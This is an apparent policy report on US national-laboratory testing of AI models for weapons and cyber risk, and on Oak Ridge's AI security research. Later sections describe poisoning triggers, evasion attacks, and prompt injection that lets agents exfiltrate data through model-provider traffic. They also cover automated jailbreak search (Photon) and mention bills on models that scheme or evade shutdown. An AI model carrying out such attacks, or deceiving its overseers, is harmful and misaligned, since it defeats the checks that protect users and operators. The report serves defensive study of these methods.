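The rule of three also requires the test prompts to be a random sample of real harmless conversations, which they weren't. Anthropic found that real traffic was "more complex and surprising" than its artificial examples. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news, so its false alarm rate in real use is not zero.

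Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, which has more context because it summarizes several flagged conversations together. This is sensible, since some false alarms from the first tool are acceptable if the second removes most of them with little effort. In principle the second tool could also detect a person who spreads a dangerous question over several conversations, although Anthropic mentions it only as a way to clear innocent people. Anthropic hasn't published how many flags the second tool removes, or whether it ever clears somebody it shouldn't.

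The evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is one anecdote. Anthropic's red team, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude some deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than another artificial test because the red team wasn't writing prompts to test the classifier. But Anthropic didn't say how many prompts there were, and they came from people imitating attackers, not from real attackers.

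The practical effect of a 5.2% miss rate depends on what Anthropic does after a flag. If a flag only blocked one answer, a user could keep rephrasing the question until one version got through, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 66%. If a flag leads Anthropic to review the whole account, each further attempt makes detection more likely, and the chance that three worrying conversations all go unnoticed is about one in 7,000. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't, because a person who finds a phrasing that works will use it again.

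### Newer models and other companies

Little public information exists about how later models were tested for nuclear weapons knowledge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. One reason was that the model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some "proxy" tasks, which stand in for parts of the work of making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For nuclear weapons, Anthropic relied on NNSA instead of running its own evaluations. NNSA gave the company only high-level results, which Anthropic didn't publish.

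The threshold behind those safeguards fits nuclear weapons poorly. Anthropic defines it as significant help to "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds". That is a plausible danger in biology, where a few people with modest equipment might do great harm. For nuclear weapons, a more realistic worry is Warren's medium-sized country, which already has trained physicists. A model could save a government weapons program months of work even if it were useless to amateurs.

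OpenAI used only unclassified information when it assessed its o1 model in December 2024. It concluded that the model couldn't meaningfully help to develop a nuclear weapon. But it acknowledged that it couldn't judge some steps of the process accurately and that a full assessment would need DOE's help, as one would expect given the regulations.

Both companies had signed agreements with the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) in August 2024 to let it test models for national security risks before release. A presidential memorandum that October called for classified testing by DOE. Anthropic's classifier was meant to reach other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt it. But sharing the method only helps if other developers want to use it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier.

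### Whether the testing is worth doing

Critics of this work can point out that the basic physics of nuclear weapons is about 80 years old and much of it is in libraries. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a below-average student, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified the design. Phillips and Morland did not need AI, so restricting chatbots' answers may protect very little. Zhang and Henderson also wonder whether restricting information is still the right tool, and suggest that governments might do better to focus on later steps.

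This is a good argument against refusing to discuss fission with students, which the classifier is partly meant to prevent, but it is less convincing when applied to expert help. Phillips produced only a paper design as a student, and nobody ever built it. Public sources also contain mistakes, and somebody without training can't easily tell which parts to believe. A model that could correct those mistakes and suggest what to try next would provide help that a library doesn't. Finding out whether a particular model can do this requires cleared testers.

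The objection about material is stronger. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large plants that are hard to hide. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), past efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded because of these two facts. A chatbot can't supply either material, and advice on design is close to worthless to a terrorist group that has none. Guards at nuclear sites are much better protection against such a group than a classifier.

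But the same paper warns that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a country needs to design a bomb and conceal the program. It simulates a future in which AI that helps weapon builders improves steadily while detection improves only in occasional steps, and uncertainty about who is building what grows between those steps. The results depend on these assumptions and don't show that current models provide such help. They do suggest that NNSA should test models on more than bomb design, because if material is the main barrier, the most dangerous thing a model could do is help somebody produce it or hide the plant.

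It also limits what the classifier can achieve. Governments with some industry of their own have the most to gain from nuclear advice, and they can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where Anthropic can't monitor them. Monitoring Claude may deter amateurs and careless professionals, which is useful, but a serious national program would have little reason to use Claude.

Outsiders can't check secret results, and this is the hardest objection to answer. If NNSA found no dangerous knowledge in Claude, that could mean that the model was safe, that its training data lacked the relevant material, or that the testers asked the wrong questions. Without the questions and scores, the public can't tell which. Anthropic benefits commercially from being able to mention the partnership, and NNSA has no obvious reason to publish its own shortcomings.

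Some of the secrecy is justified, for the reasons Hanke and colleagues gave for keeping test details private. But the Code of Federal Regulations forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. It also recommends putting Restricted Data in a separate classified addendum when it is important that the public see as much as possible. NNSA could therefore publish a short account of how many testers took part, which models they tested, how long they tested them, and whether each newer model did better than the last. It could leave the details to cleared government auditors. An adversary might learn something even from a bare trend, so NNSA would have to judge how much to say.

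Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold details of the classifier's testing and use. Outsiders could judge the claim of zero false positives if they knew how many harmless prompts were tested, whether Anthropic held any back for a final test, what share of traffic it monitors and what proportion of flags turn out to be mistakes. These details would be of almost no use to someone building a weapon.

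## Biological, chemical and cyber testing, and the federal orders behind it

The federal government also wants to know whether AI models could help people make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer networks. Starting in 2023, presidents gave DOE written orders to help find out, but in June 2026 President Trump rescinded the last public order that told DOE to test models. The laboratories' role in this work now depends largely on voluntary agreements that the Commerce Department negotiates with AI companies.

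### What four presidential documents told DOE to do

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, gave DOE its broadest task. DOE had 270 days to plan evaluation tools and testbeds, which it would then build as far as the law and its budget allowed. According to the Federal Register (2023), the tools had to cover "nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure, and energy-security threats or hazards". DOE also had to develop guardrails against these threats. Homeland Security had to consult DOE and report to the president on whether AI could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

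President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to a U.S. Code note on the legal site CounselStack. Another order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. But National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which Biden had signed on October 24, 2024, stayed in force for another 16 months.

NSM-25 divided testing by subject and by whether it was classified, according to the copy in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). Commerce's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, would lead unclassified testing of new models for biological, chemical and cyber risks. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified cyber tests. DOE would lead on nuclear and radiological risk, mainly through NNSA. DOE had to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, testing it as delivered and, where appropriate,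 after retraining that might improve performance. Every year it had to send the president its findings and a statement on whether its testing methods were good enough.

The memorandum was more tentative on chemical and biological weapons. DOE, Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to write a roadmap for classified tests, and DOE had 270 days to "establish a pilot project to provide expertise, infrastructure, and facilities" for the tests. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody "misconstrued" the tests as weapons development. The United States has renounced biological weapons by treaty, and a secret program to test whether AI can help make them might look to another government like a weapons program.

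DOE's testing deadlines under NSM-25 fell between February and July 2025. By then, a new administration had taken office and revoked the order the deadlines came from.

Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, is about the cyber abilities of AI models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified process for measuring those abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out mandatory licensing. It doesn't name DOE, which could take part only as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate". The omission is a little odd, because the order is partly meant to protect local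 utilities, and DOE's laboratories know a lot about the power grid.

Three days later the president replaced NSM-25. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) names the Secretary of Energy in six places:

- DOE, the Pentagon, the intelligence director and the NSA must form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft. These may include joint red-team exercises.
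- DOE must help plan secure computing facilities, including an "AI test range for national security use cases".
- It must help set up exchanges of data and models with defense and intelligence agencies.
- Through the Genesis Mission, it must "develop capabilities for applying AI to national security missions".
- It must contribute to a joint strategy on AI risk management and assurance.
- Officials must consult it about a reserve of outside AI experts.

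None of this directs DOE to test a model for nuclear, biological or chemical danger. The memorandum does call for standard methods of testing AI for national security, but it assigns that work to the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and to the intelligence director.

| Document | Nuclear | Biological and chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | DOE | DOE builds tools; Homeland Security reports | DOE, for threats to infrastructure and energy |
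| NSM-25 | DOE | Commerce; DOE pilot for classified tests | Commerce; NSA for classified tests |
| Order 14409 | Nobody | Nobody | NSA, Treasury and Homeland Security |
| NSPM-11 (public text) | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

DOE may still test models. NSPM-11 does not change its legal powers, and NNSA was testing Claude before NSM-25 existed. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, which could contain a secret testing task. But without a public order, officials have less to cite when they defend a testing budget. The requirement to tell the president every year whether the methods work is also gone.

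The White House's *Fact Sheet* says NSM-25 was dropped because it imposed "ideological mandates" and made the government dependent on single vendors. Neither reason has much to do with weapons testing, so DOE's task was probably dropped because it was part of the document, not because anyone objected to it.

One clause in NSPM-11 may help testers. Agencies must end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant waivers of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". The president's February 2026 ban on Anthropic's products had no such exception.

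### How the TRAINS Taskforce works

The laboratories' main route into this testing is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute founded on November 20, 2024. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten laboratories among the first members: the three weapons laboratories, Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. The Pentagon, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health joined too. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of Commerce that houses CAISI.)

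The taskforce has no power to demand a model. CAISI gets models through agreements with developers, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes roughly this process:

1. A developer signs an agreement with CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026.
2. The developer supplies a model, sometimes before release and frequently with its safeguards reduced or removed.
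3. CAISI evaluates it, and specialists from other agencies may join in. The agreements allow for testing in classified environments.
4. The specialists give feedback through TRAINS. Any change the developer then makes to the model is voluntary.

Reducing the safeguards matters because a model's refusal to answer a question about a pathogen shows only that the safeguards worked that time, not whether the model could give a useful answer to someone who got around them. The version with reduced safeguards is closer to the worst case, but it doesn't show how hard the public version is to misuse, so a careful tester needs both.

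CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. In its announcement, NIST didn't break these down by subject, say how many involved a DOE laboratory, or mention whether any developer delayed or changed a model as a result. It also didn't say where the classified test sites are, although the weapons laboratories and the NSA are obvious candidates. An outsider therefore can't follow a TRAINS evaluation from start to finish, but can follow an evaluation at Los Alamos that began four months before the taskforce existed.

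### One evaluation from access to report

On July 10, 2024, OpenAI (2024) and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study of whether AI could help people do practical biology. Both cited Biden's order as one reason for it. Earlier tests had used written tasks, and Los Alamos reported that GPT-4 had given "mild uplift", meaning people did slightly better with the model than without it. Because knowing the steps of an experiment is different from carrying them out, the new study would put people in a real laboratory with GPT-4o, which could see through a camera and talk to them. OpenAI planned to test both experts and novices.

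The results came out 17 months later. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. OpenAI provided the models and technical advice, and Los Alamos paid from its own research funds. A human-subjects review board approved the plan.

In early trials, volunteers found GPT-4o's voice and video distracting, and the model kept telling them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The researchers switched to o1, a text-based reasoning model, with web research turned on. They randomly assigned five people to use o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet without AI.

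Every participant had the same harmless task, a standard exercise in which common bacteria receive a gene and produce a precursor of insulin. It took about three days, and participants who failed could try again. Observers watched for safety, and an expert briefly helped anyone who got stuck. At the end, mass spectrometry showed whether the protein was present.

| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
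|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1 at the first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group did better on every measure, but only by one or two people. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance alone would still give its group a first-attempt lead at least this large about 26% of the time, and would give it the lead in confirmed protein 50% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistically significant results. They describe the results as "consistent with" uplift, which is fair, but the results are also consistent with no uplift.

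The task was also too easy to separate the groups well, since most of the people without AI eventually finished it. The expert's help made this worse because it would have helped people in the internet group finish when they might otherwise have given up. The study may therefore understate what ChatGPT contributed.

The paper concludes from this that studies of its kind should mostly give up on statistical significance and describe in detail where people get stuck and what the AI does about it. For a rough estimate of how many people the AI group needs, it suggests dividing one by the chance that an attacker would quit after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group needs about 100 people. By the same rule, a group of five is enough only for a less determined attacker, with a 20% chance of quitting.

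Detailed observation helps in designing safeguards. For example, the red-button problem led the authors to suggest that a chatbot could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. But detailed observation doesn't show whether a model is safe to release. The authors respond that nobody currently uses these studies for a yes-or-no decision. That is doubtful, because Anthropic had already tied stricter safeguards to a threshold for how much a model helps people with basic scientific training.

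A much larger trial outside the DOE laboratories did use conventional statistics. In the preregistered study *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI between June and August 2025. The tasks together stood in for a more advanced virology workflow. AI did not substantially increase the number of people who completed the complex procedures, though it was associated with a modest benefit in performance. The trial, which came out two months after the Los Alamos pilot, provides much better evidence.

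Both trials are now mainly useful as baselines, because the models they tested are well over a year old. Romero-Severson and colleagues foresaw this problem, arguing that laboratory trials take too long to repeat for every new model. They recommend running a few large trials, identifying exactly where AI helps, and writing automated tests for those points. That seems right, as long as someone occasionally checks in the laboratory that the automated tests still predict what people can do.

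Neither trial appears to have needed weapons data or a classified computer. Los Alamos had skilled biologists, equipment and a review board, but many universities have these too. Biological testing might need a DOE laboratory only when it uses secret information about threats, which was the purpose of the pilot project in NSM-25.

### Announced work without public results

The paper omits parts of the Los Alamos study described in the 2024 announcements. It has no results for experts, although Los Alamos's own announcement mentioned testing only experts. It also has no success rates for GPT-4o with voice and vision, which were supposed to be the study's new element. Switching to o1 was sensible but changed the question being studied.

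Later descriptions of the study are also more confident than the data justify. The published numbers come from ten non-biologists using text. Five months before the paper came out, Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". In July 2026 OpenAI was still describing the project as a study of how scientists could safely use "multimodal AI systems", which handle images and sound as well as text.

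Other announced work has left even less of a public trace:

- **Tools under the 2023 order.** DOE had to be able to evaluate biological, chemical and infrastructure threats. It has described this work in general terms, but seems to have published no scores for any model.
- **The roadmap and pilot for classified chemical and biological tests.** There is no public sign that DOE completed either one before the president rescinded NSM-25.
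- **The yearly assessments for the president.** NSM-25 didn't require DOE to publish them.
- **Joint exercises by TRAINS.** The founding announcement promised shared risk assessments and red teaming, but no report that describes a particular laboratory's part in one appears to be public.

Much of this may have happened in secret. The orders didn't commit DOE to publishing the work, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that DOE did nothing. That record is thinnest in chemistry and cyber, where there seems to be no laboratory study comparable to the Los Alamos pilot, with a control group and published success rates. There are good reasons to keep the details of biological and chemical tests secret, but they don't explain why DOE couldn't say publicly whether the pilot exists.

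### Bills that would make DOE a permanent tester

The most far-reaching proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025. It would require DOE to set up a testing program within 90 days. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Releasing a model without taking part would cost at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

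The bill sets no safety criteria, and a developer that cooperates could release its model whatever the tests find. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports instead that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met safety criteria. DOE would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days. The recommendations could include licensing and options for nationalization.

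The bill also covers "scheming", which it defines as deceiving human operators, for example by hiding abilities or trying to evade shutdown. DOE would therefore have to study deception, which none of its current public programs does. The bill's definition of "loss of control" includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Taken literally, that covers ordinary software errors, so DOE would have to decide which incidents to count.

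As of June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page *S. 2938* (2025) shows no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced a narrower bill, the ATOMIC Act, in the House in 2026. It would have DOE's laboratories test models for nuclear risks before release, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). It would apply to developers that had invested $2 billion in AI over five years or used very large amounts of computing. The incidents it covers include a model producing Restricted Data and a model scheming in connection with nuclear weapons. An aide to Maloy described the bill as research, "not putting guardrails on it".

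Other proposals give the leading role to the Commerce Department or leave it open. A bill by Senator Todd Young, S. 3952, would write NIST's AI center into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. In October 2026 its co-sponsor Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, went further and proposed a framework for "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The framework has no legislative text yet. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to appeal in court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the tests.

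### DOE, Commerce or neither

The usual argument for DOE is its capacity. The findings in the 2024 Senate bill cite more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at the laboratories, and NNSA's classified computers. But few of those people evaluate AI models. As with FASST, the argument is strong mainly for nuclear questions, so it supports the ATOMIC Act much better than it supports the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would also have DOE study harm to civil liberties and labor markets.

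Hawley and Blumenthal also promise "real transparency", according to Capitol Releases' *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Their program would make AI companies more transparent to DOE but would do less for the public, because the testing would be classified, the reports would go to the developers, and the bill doesn't require DOE to publish them.

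Commerce has an advantage because it already does the work. CAISI has the agreements and the experience of more than 40 evaluations, and it can call on DOE's specialists through TRAINS. NIST also doesn't build frontier models or run a program like Genesis that depends on the companies' contributions. But developers take part voluntarily and could stop.

Some people want neither department in charge. The White House has warned that regulation could slow innovation and help China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Cruz has talked about "independent judges". A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that tests concerning biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while an outside group might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests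 that outside researchers can also do some of the biological testing.

The aide's way of dividing the work is the most convincing, and it resembles the one in NSM-25. Congress could require developers to give their models to CAISI. CAISI would then send nuclear questions and any classified biology to DOE, and hire outside testers for much of the rest. None of the current bills would set up quite this arrangement.

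The Hawley–Blumenthal bill will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but it would probably return to the Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wants NIST to set the standards. DOE is therefore more likely to provide specialist help to other testers than to run a mandatory program.

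## Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research and similar groups

The Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research (CAISER) at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, mostly studies what an attacker could do to an AI model, whereas tests for nuclear, biological and cyber risks measure what a person could do using one. Much of CAISER's work uses public methods on unclassified computers, so it is a good case for asking what a national laboratory adds to research that universities also do.

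### What a laboratory center is

Oak Ridge started CAISER in September 2023, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems*. A center of this kind is a named group within the laboratory, with a director, a share of some people's time, and money for particular projects. Many of CAISER's staff also belong to other groups at the laboratory. The CAISER paper *Lantern* (Young, Brogan and colleagues, 2025), for example, has five authors. One works in a machine learning group, another leads a group on sensors and biometrics, and a third works in data science. The other two are Edmon Begoli, the center's founding director, and Amir Sadovnik, its research lead. Oak Ridge's main pages on CAISER give no headcount or budget, so the center's size is hard to judge.

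The center's first federal partners were the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate and the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research*. By 2025 it was also working with DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. Oak Ridge has also paid for some of the work from its own discretionary research funds.

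CAISER's tasks are to study weaknesses in AI, test AI products, write reports for its partners and educate the public. It began with four subjects: cybersecurity, biometrics, satellite imagery and nuclear nonproliferation. In each, someone may have a strong reason to fool the AI. A traveler might want to defeat face recognition, and a government might want its new building to look like a warehouse in satellite images.

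In April 2024 Begoli said that the center worked on problems "nobody is truly systematically looking at", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Energy Researchers Aim For Holistic Approach to AI Issues*. That was an exaggeration, since Young and colleagues mention thousands of papers, going back to 2013, on just one kind of attack. His claim is more defensible if he meant complete systems in government use, which academics rarely get to examine.

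The center also studies how people use AI to cause harm. Begoli and a colleague made a video of a fake person by merging their own faces and using Begoli's voice. It took about two hours and cost $10. Begoli estimated that proving such a video fake would take months and more than $100,000. He didn't explain the estimate, but even a tenth of that amount would be far more than the video cost to make.

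CAISER's best-known university partner is Vanderbilt, in Nashville. Their partnership focuses on assurance for military AI (Vanderbilt University, *Tennessee institutions partner to develop dependable AI for national security applications*, 2024). According to FORNL (2024), a group of the laboratory's supporters, it would start with autonomous Air Force vehicles such as the X-62A, an experimental fighter jet that AI can fly. The partners would supply evidence that such systems meet the Pentagon's rules for "continuous authorization to operate", a standing permission that depends on constant monitoring instead of occasional inspections.

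One of the partnership's stated goals is to give officials the "confidence to rapidly adopt and deploy" AI. This is slightly worrying for a testing program, because a good test should also be able to reduce confidence. The partners didn't announce what result would lead them to advise against using a system.

The center now assesses hardware, data suppliers and the people around a model as well as the model itself, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Staff test AI cyber defenses on a simulated network with real types of malware, and they work with another Oak Ridge laboratory on drones and robots. The center also develops very small AI models for sensors and surveillance drones.

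### What goes wrong, and how researchers measure it

NIST, the federal standards institute, maintains a standard catalog of attacks on AI. The edition by NIST (2025) covers poisoning, evasion, breaches of privacy and misuse. A draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), came out on November 9, with comments due by December 18. According to NIST's notice of the draft (2026), it concentrates on attacks on agents. Leaving misuse aside, these are the main problems:

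- **Poisoned training data.** An attacker plants false examples in the data before training. The model may simply become less accurate, or it may work normally until it meets a hidden trigger. To measure this, researchers train one copy on clean data and another on data they have corrupted themselves, then compare the two. They also record how little corrupted data was enough. A trigger is hard to find with an ordinary accuracy test, because the test is unlikely to contain it.
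- **Misleading inputs.** The model is sound, but someone changes what it sees. A few pieces of black tape can make a stop sign unrecognizable to a car's software. Specialists call this evasion. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that the model gets wrong.
- **Extraction of private data.** Someone questions a finished model and works out what was in its training data. Researchers count how many real records they can recover, or how much better than a coin toss they can tell whether a particular person's record was included.
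- **Manipulation of agents.** An agent reads a web page or file that contains hostile instructions and follows them. Researchers give an agent an ordinary job in a simulated setting, plant such instructions, and count how often it obeys. They also count how often it still finishes the job, since an agent that refuses everything is secure but useless.

The privacy problem came up in Begoli's field before CAISER existed. At a press session in April 2024, the center's leaders recalled earlier research on cancer and suicide prevention, when nobody could give them a proper answer about whether an outsider might recover private data from a trained model, which turned out to be possible (Defense Writers Group, 2024).

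Agents are the newest problem for the laboratories and probably the most urgent, because the Genesis Mission platform is supposed to run so many of them. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a possible attack on a supercomputer. Hostile text takes over an agent that has a valid login, so access controls don't flag it. The agent then sends data out inside its encrypted traffic to the company that hosts its language model. Security software has trouble reading that traffic, and the agent is supposed to communicate with that company anyway. The attack is possible because language models don't reliably separate instructions from the material they are reading. Some ways of marking or structuring untrusted text provide a partial defense.

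Oak Ridge has reason to care about the security of AI agents. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a benchmark paper on the subject, cites a 2025 paper about using AI agents for experiments at the laboratory's computing and manufacturing facilities.

### Lantern and the limits of the success rate

CAISER's Lantern software addresses a problem with the attack success rate, the percentage of images on which an attack fools a model. Academics normally measure this over a large set of images, but Young and colleagues point out that a real attacker wouldn't do this. Someone who wants to keep a face recognition system from matching their photograph only has to alter that photograph, and can keep adjusting the attack until it works and the image still looks natural. An attack that succeeds on 2% of 1,000 images seems weak, but it fools the model on 20 images, and an attacker who can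 choose the image needs only one of them.

Lantern lets a person work in this way without writing code:

1. The user picks a model and uploads an image.
2. The user picks an attack, adjusts its settings and, if they like, marks the part of the image it may change.
3. Lantern runs the attack and displays the original, the altered image and the difference between them.
4. The user looks at the result and tries again.

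In one of the paper's two examples, the user tries to make a model classify a photograph of a minivan as a sports car by changing only the area around the bumper. Young and colleagues report that this worked, although their text gives the model's new answer as "minivan", presumably by mistake. The other example involves face recognition. A setting called ε limits how much the attack may alter the photograph. With the standard attack, values above 0.1 left obvious noise. Changing how the software measured the size of the alteration made the attack much harder to see.

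These two demonstrations can't show how often models fail. The paper reports no success rates, and the researchers would like to add more quantitative results. Lantern is better understood as a supplement to bulk testing, useful when a specialist knows the setting well. For example, a satellite image analyst would know which part of a roof someone could plausibly repaint.

Lantern required little that only a national laboratory has. Its attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library with more than 30 evasion attacks, and its screens come from another free package. A good graduate student could build something similar, but the laboratory has the advantage that the analysts work nearby.

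### Photon, and what 60,000 prompts an hour means

Photon automates the search for weaknesses in AI models. It runs on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer, the first computer to reach one exaflop. In arguing for Photon in 2025, Begoli told GovCIO Media & Research that a manual assessment takes months, but an agency may want to start using a model within a month.

The laboratory announced Photon in March 2026, according to a news list from OLCF (2026), the center that runs Frontier. Photon adapts DeepHyper, a program that normally helps scientists design neural networks by looking for the combination of settings that works best, such as how many layers a network has and how fast it learns. In *Scalable Training of Trustworthy and Energy-Efficient Predictive Graph Foundation Models* (2024), for instance, researchers used DeepHyper on as many as 8,560 of Frontier's nodes to train 67 versions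 of a materials model at once. Photon instead looks for the attack settings that make a model fail most.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* describes the procedure:

1. Photon starts with known attacks from a catalog of published research and tries them on the target model.
2. It varies the attacks that do best, changing their settings to make them more effective.
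3. Meanwhile it keeps trying different approaches, in case the early successes have drawn it away from a worse weakness elsewhere.
4. Many copies of the attacking program work at once and share what they find, without a central manager that they would have to wait for.
5. The search ends when further attempts no longer make the model perform worse.

The third step is important because a search that only improves its best attack so far can get stuck refining one method when a different one would work better.

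Oak Ridge reports that Photon can run 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour. These are inputs designed to get a model past its restrictions. Photon kept 1,920 of Frontier's graphics processors (GPUs), at most about a twentieth of the machine, busy more than 95% of the time. That is an engineering achievement, since programs on this scale lose a lot of time waiting for each other. The laboratory adds that human red teams could need years for the same work. This is about right for one person, who would need two and a half years of full-time work at five minutes per prompt, but a team of 30 could finish in a month.

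All of these figures describe speed. Oak Ridge didn't name the models it attacked or publish the share of prompts that worked, so outsiders can't tell what Photon found. The following results would be more informative:

- **The success rate for each model**, preferably including some well-known open-weight models that other researchers could test again.
- **A comparison with simpler methods.** If 60,000 random variations of known jailbreaks did nearly as well, the clever search would add little.
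- **The number of distinct weaknesses.** A thousand successful prompts could be a thousand wordings of the same trick, and the developer would have one thing to fix.
- **The error rate of the grading.** Nobody can read 60,000 answers an hour, so software must decide which attacks succeeded. If it mistook 1% of refusals for successes, it could produce up to 600 false findings an hour.

Oak Ridge's claim that Photon offers a "comprehensive understanding" of a model under attack is also too strong. Photon begins with published attacks, so it is likely to be best at finding stronger versions of known attacks. Its settings might not be able to express a really new kind of attack. When the search stops finding improvements, the model may be secure against that family of attacks, or the search may be missing stronger ones.

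Photon is still useful despite these doubts. Sadovnik said in 2024 that red teaming was still immature, and an automatic search that anyone at the laboratory can repeat is better than relying on a few experts with good intuitions. Oak Ridge could settle most of the doubts by publishing a technical paper on Photon's tests of a few public models, which would reveal no secrets.

### Defenses and forecasts from Oak Ridge

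Other Oak Ridge researchers work on stopping jailbreaks. The Department of Energy's *SelfGrader* (2026) describes a detection method from a team that includes O. Kotevska of Oak Ridge. Earlier detectors were slow or gave unstable results. SelfGrader uses the model's logits, which are the scores the model assigns to every possible next piece of text before it chooses one. It uses them to calculate both how malicious and how harmless a prompt appears, and combining the two makes the judgment more robust. Because the method needs access to the logits, it suits a developer or someone with an open-weight model better than an ordinary customer. A collection of jailbreaks like Photon's would be a natural test set.

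DOE's Office of Science funded SelfGrader through its computing research program, so CAISER is one part of Oak Ridge's work on these questions. CAISER handles security within the laboratory's wider AI Initiative, whose other two areas are trustworthiness and energy efficiency, according to R&D World's *AI takes center stage at ORNL, where potential meets risk* (2025).

Other papers consider how attackers might use AI in the future. Intruders often avoid detection by using legitimate programs already on the victim's computer, a practice called "living off the land". *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when those programs include a language model. The intruder could then use that model instead of bringing in suspicious software or contacting an outside chatbot. An earlier paper by some of the same authors, *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025),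 discusses AI agents and cyber conflict. Because such papers are about possible future attacks, their value depends on whether defenders prepare for the right ones.

### Argonne, Pacific Northwest and Livermore

Argonne's researchers concentrate on AI models that help scientists. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026) divides the problem into reliability, safety and security. Reliability means that answers are correct and reproducible, while safety includes avoiding accidental physical harm, such as an explosion after bad advice about chemicals.

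Argonne National Laboratory's *Making LLMs safer for scientific applications* reports that most tests of resistance to attack are for general chatbots. These tests may check whether a model will write a threatening letter, but not whether a false number planted in a paper leads it to recommend the wrong temperature. Argonne's team therefore uses several AI agents to generate security tests about science, along with a layered defense.

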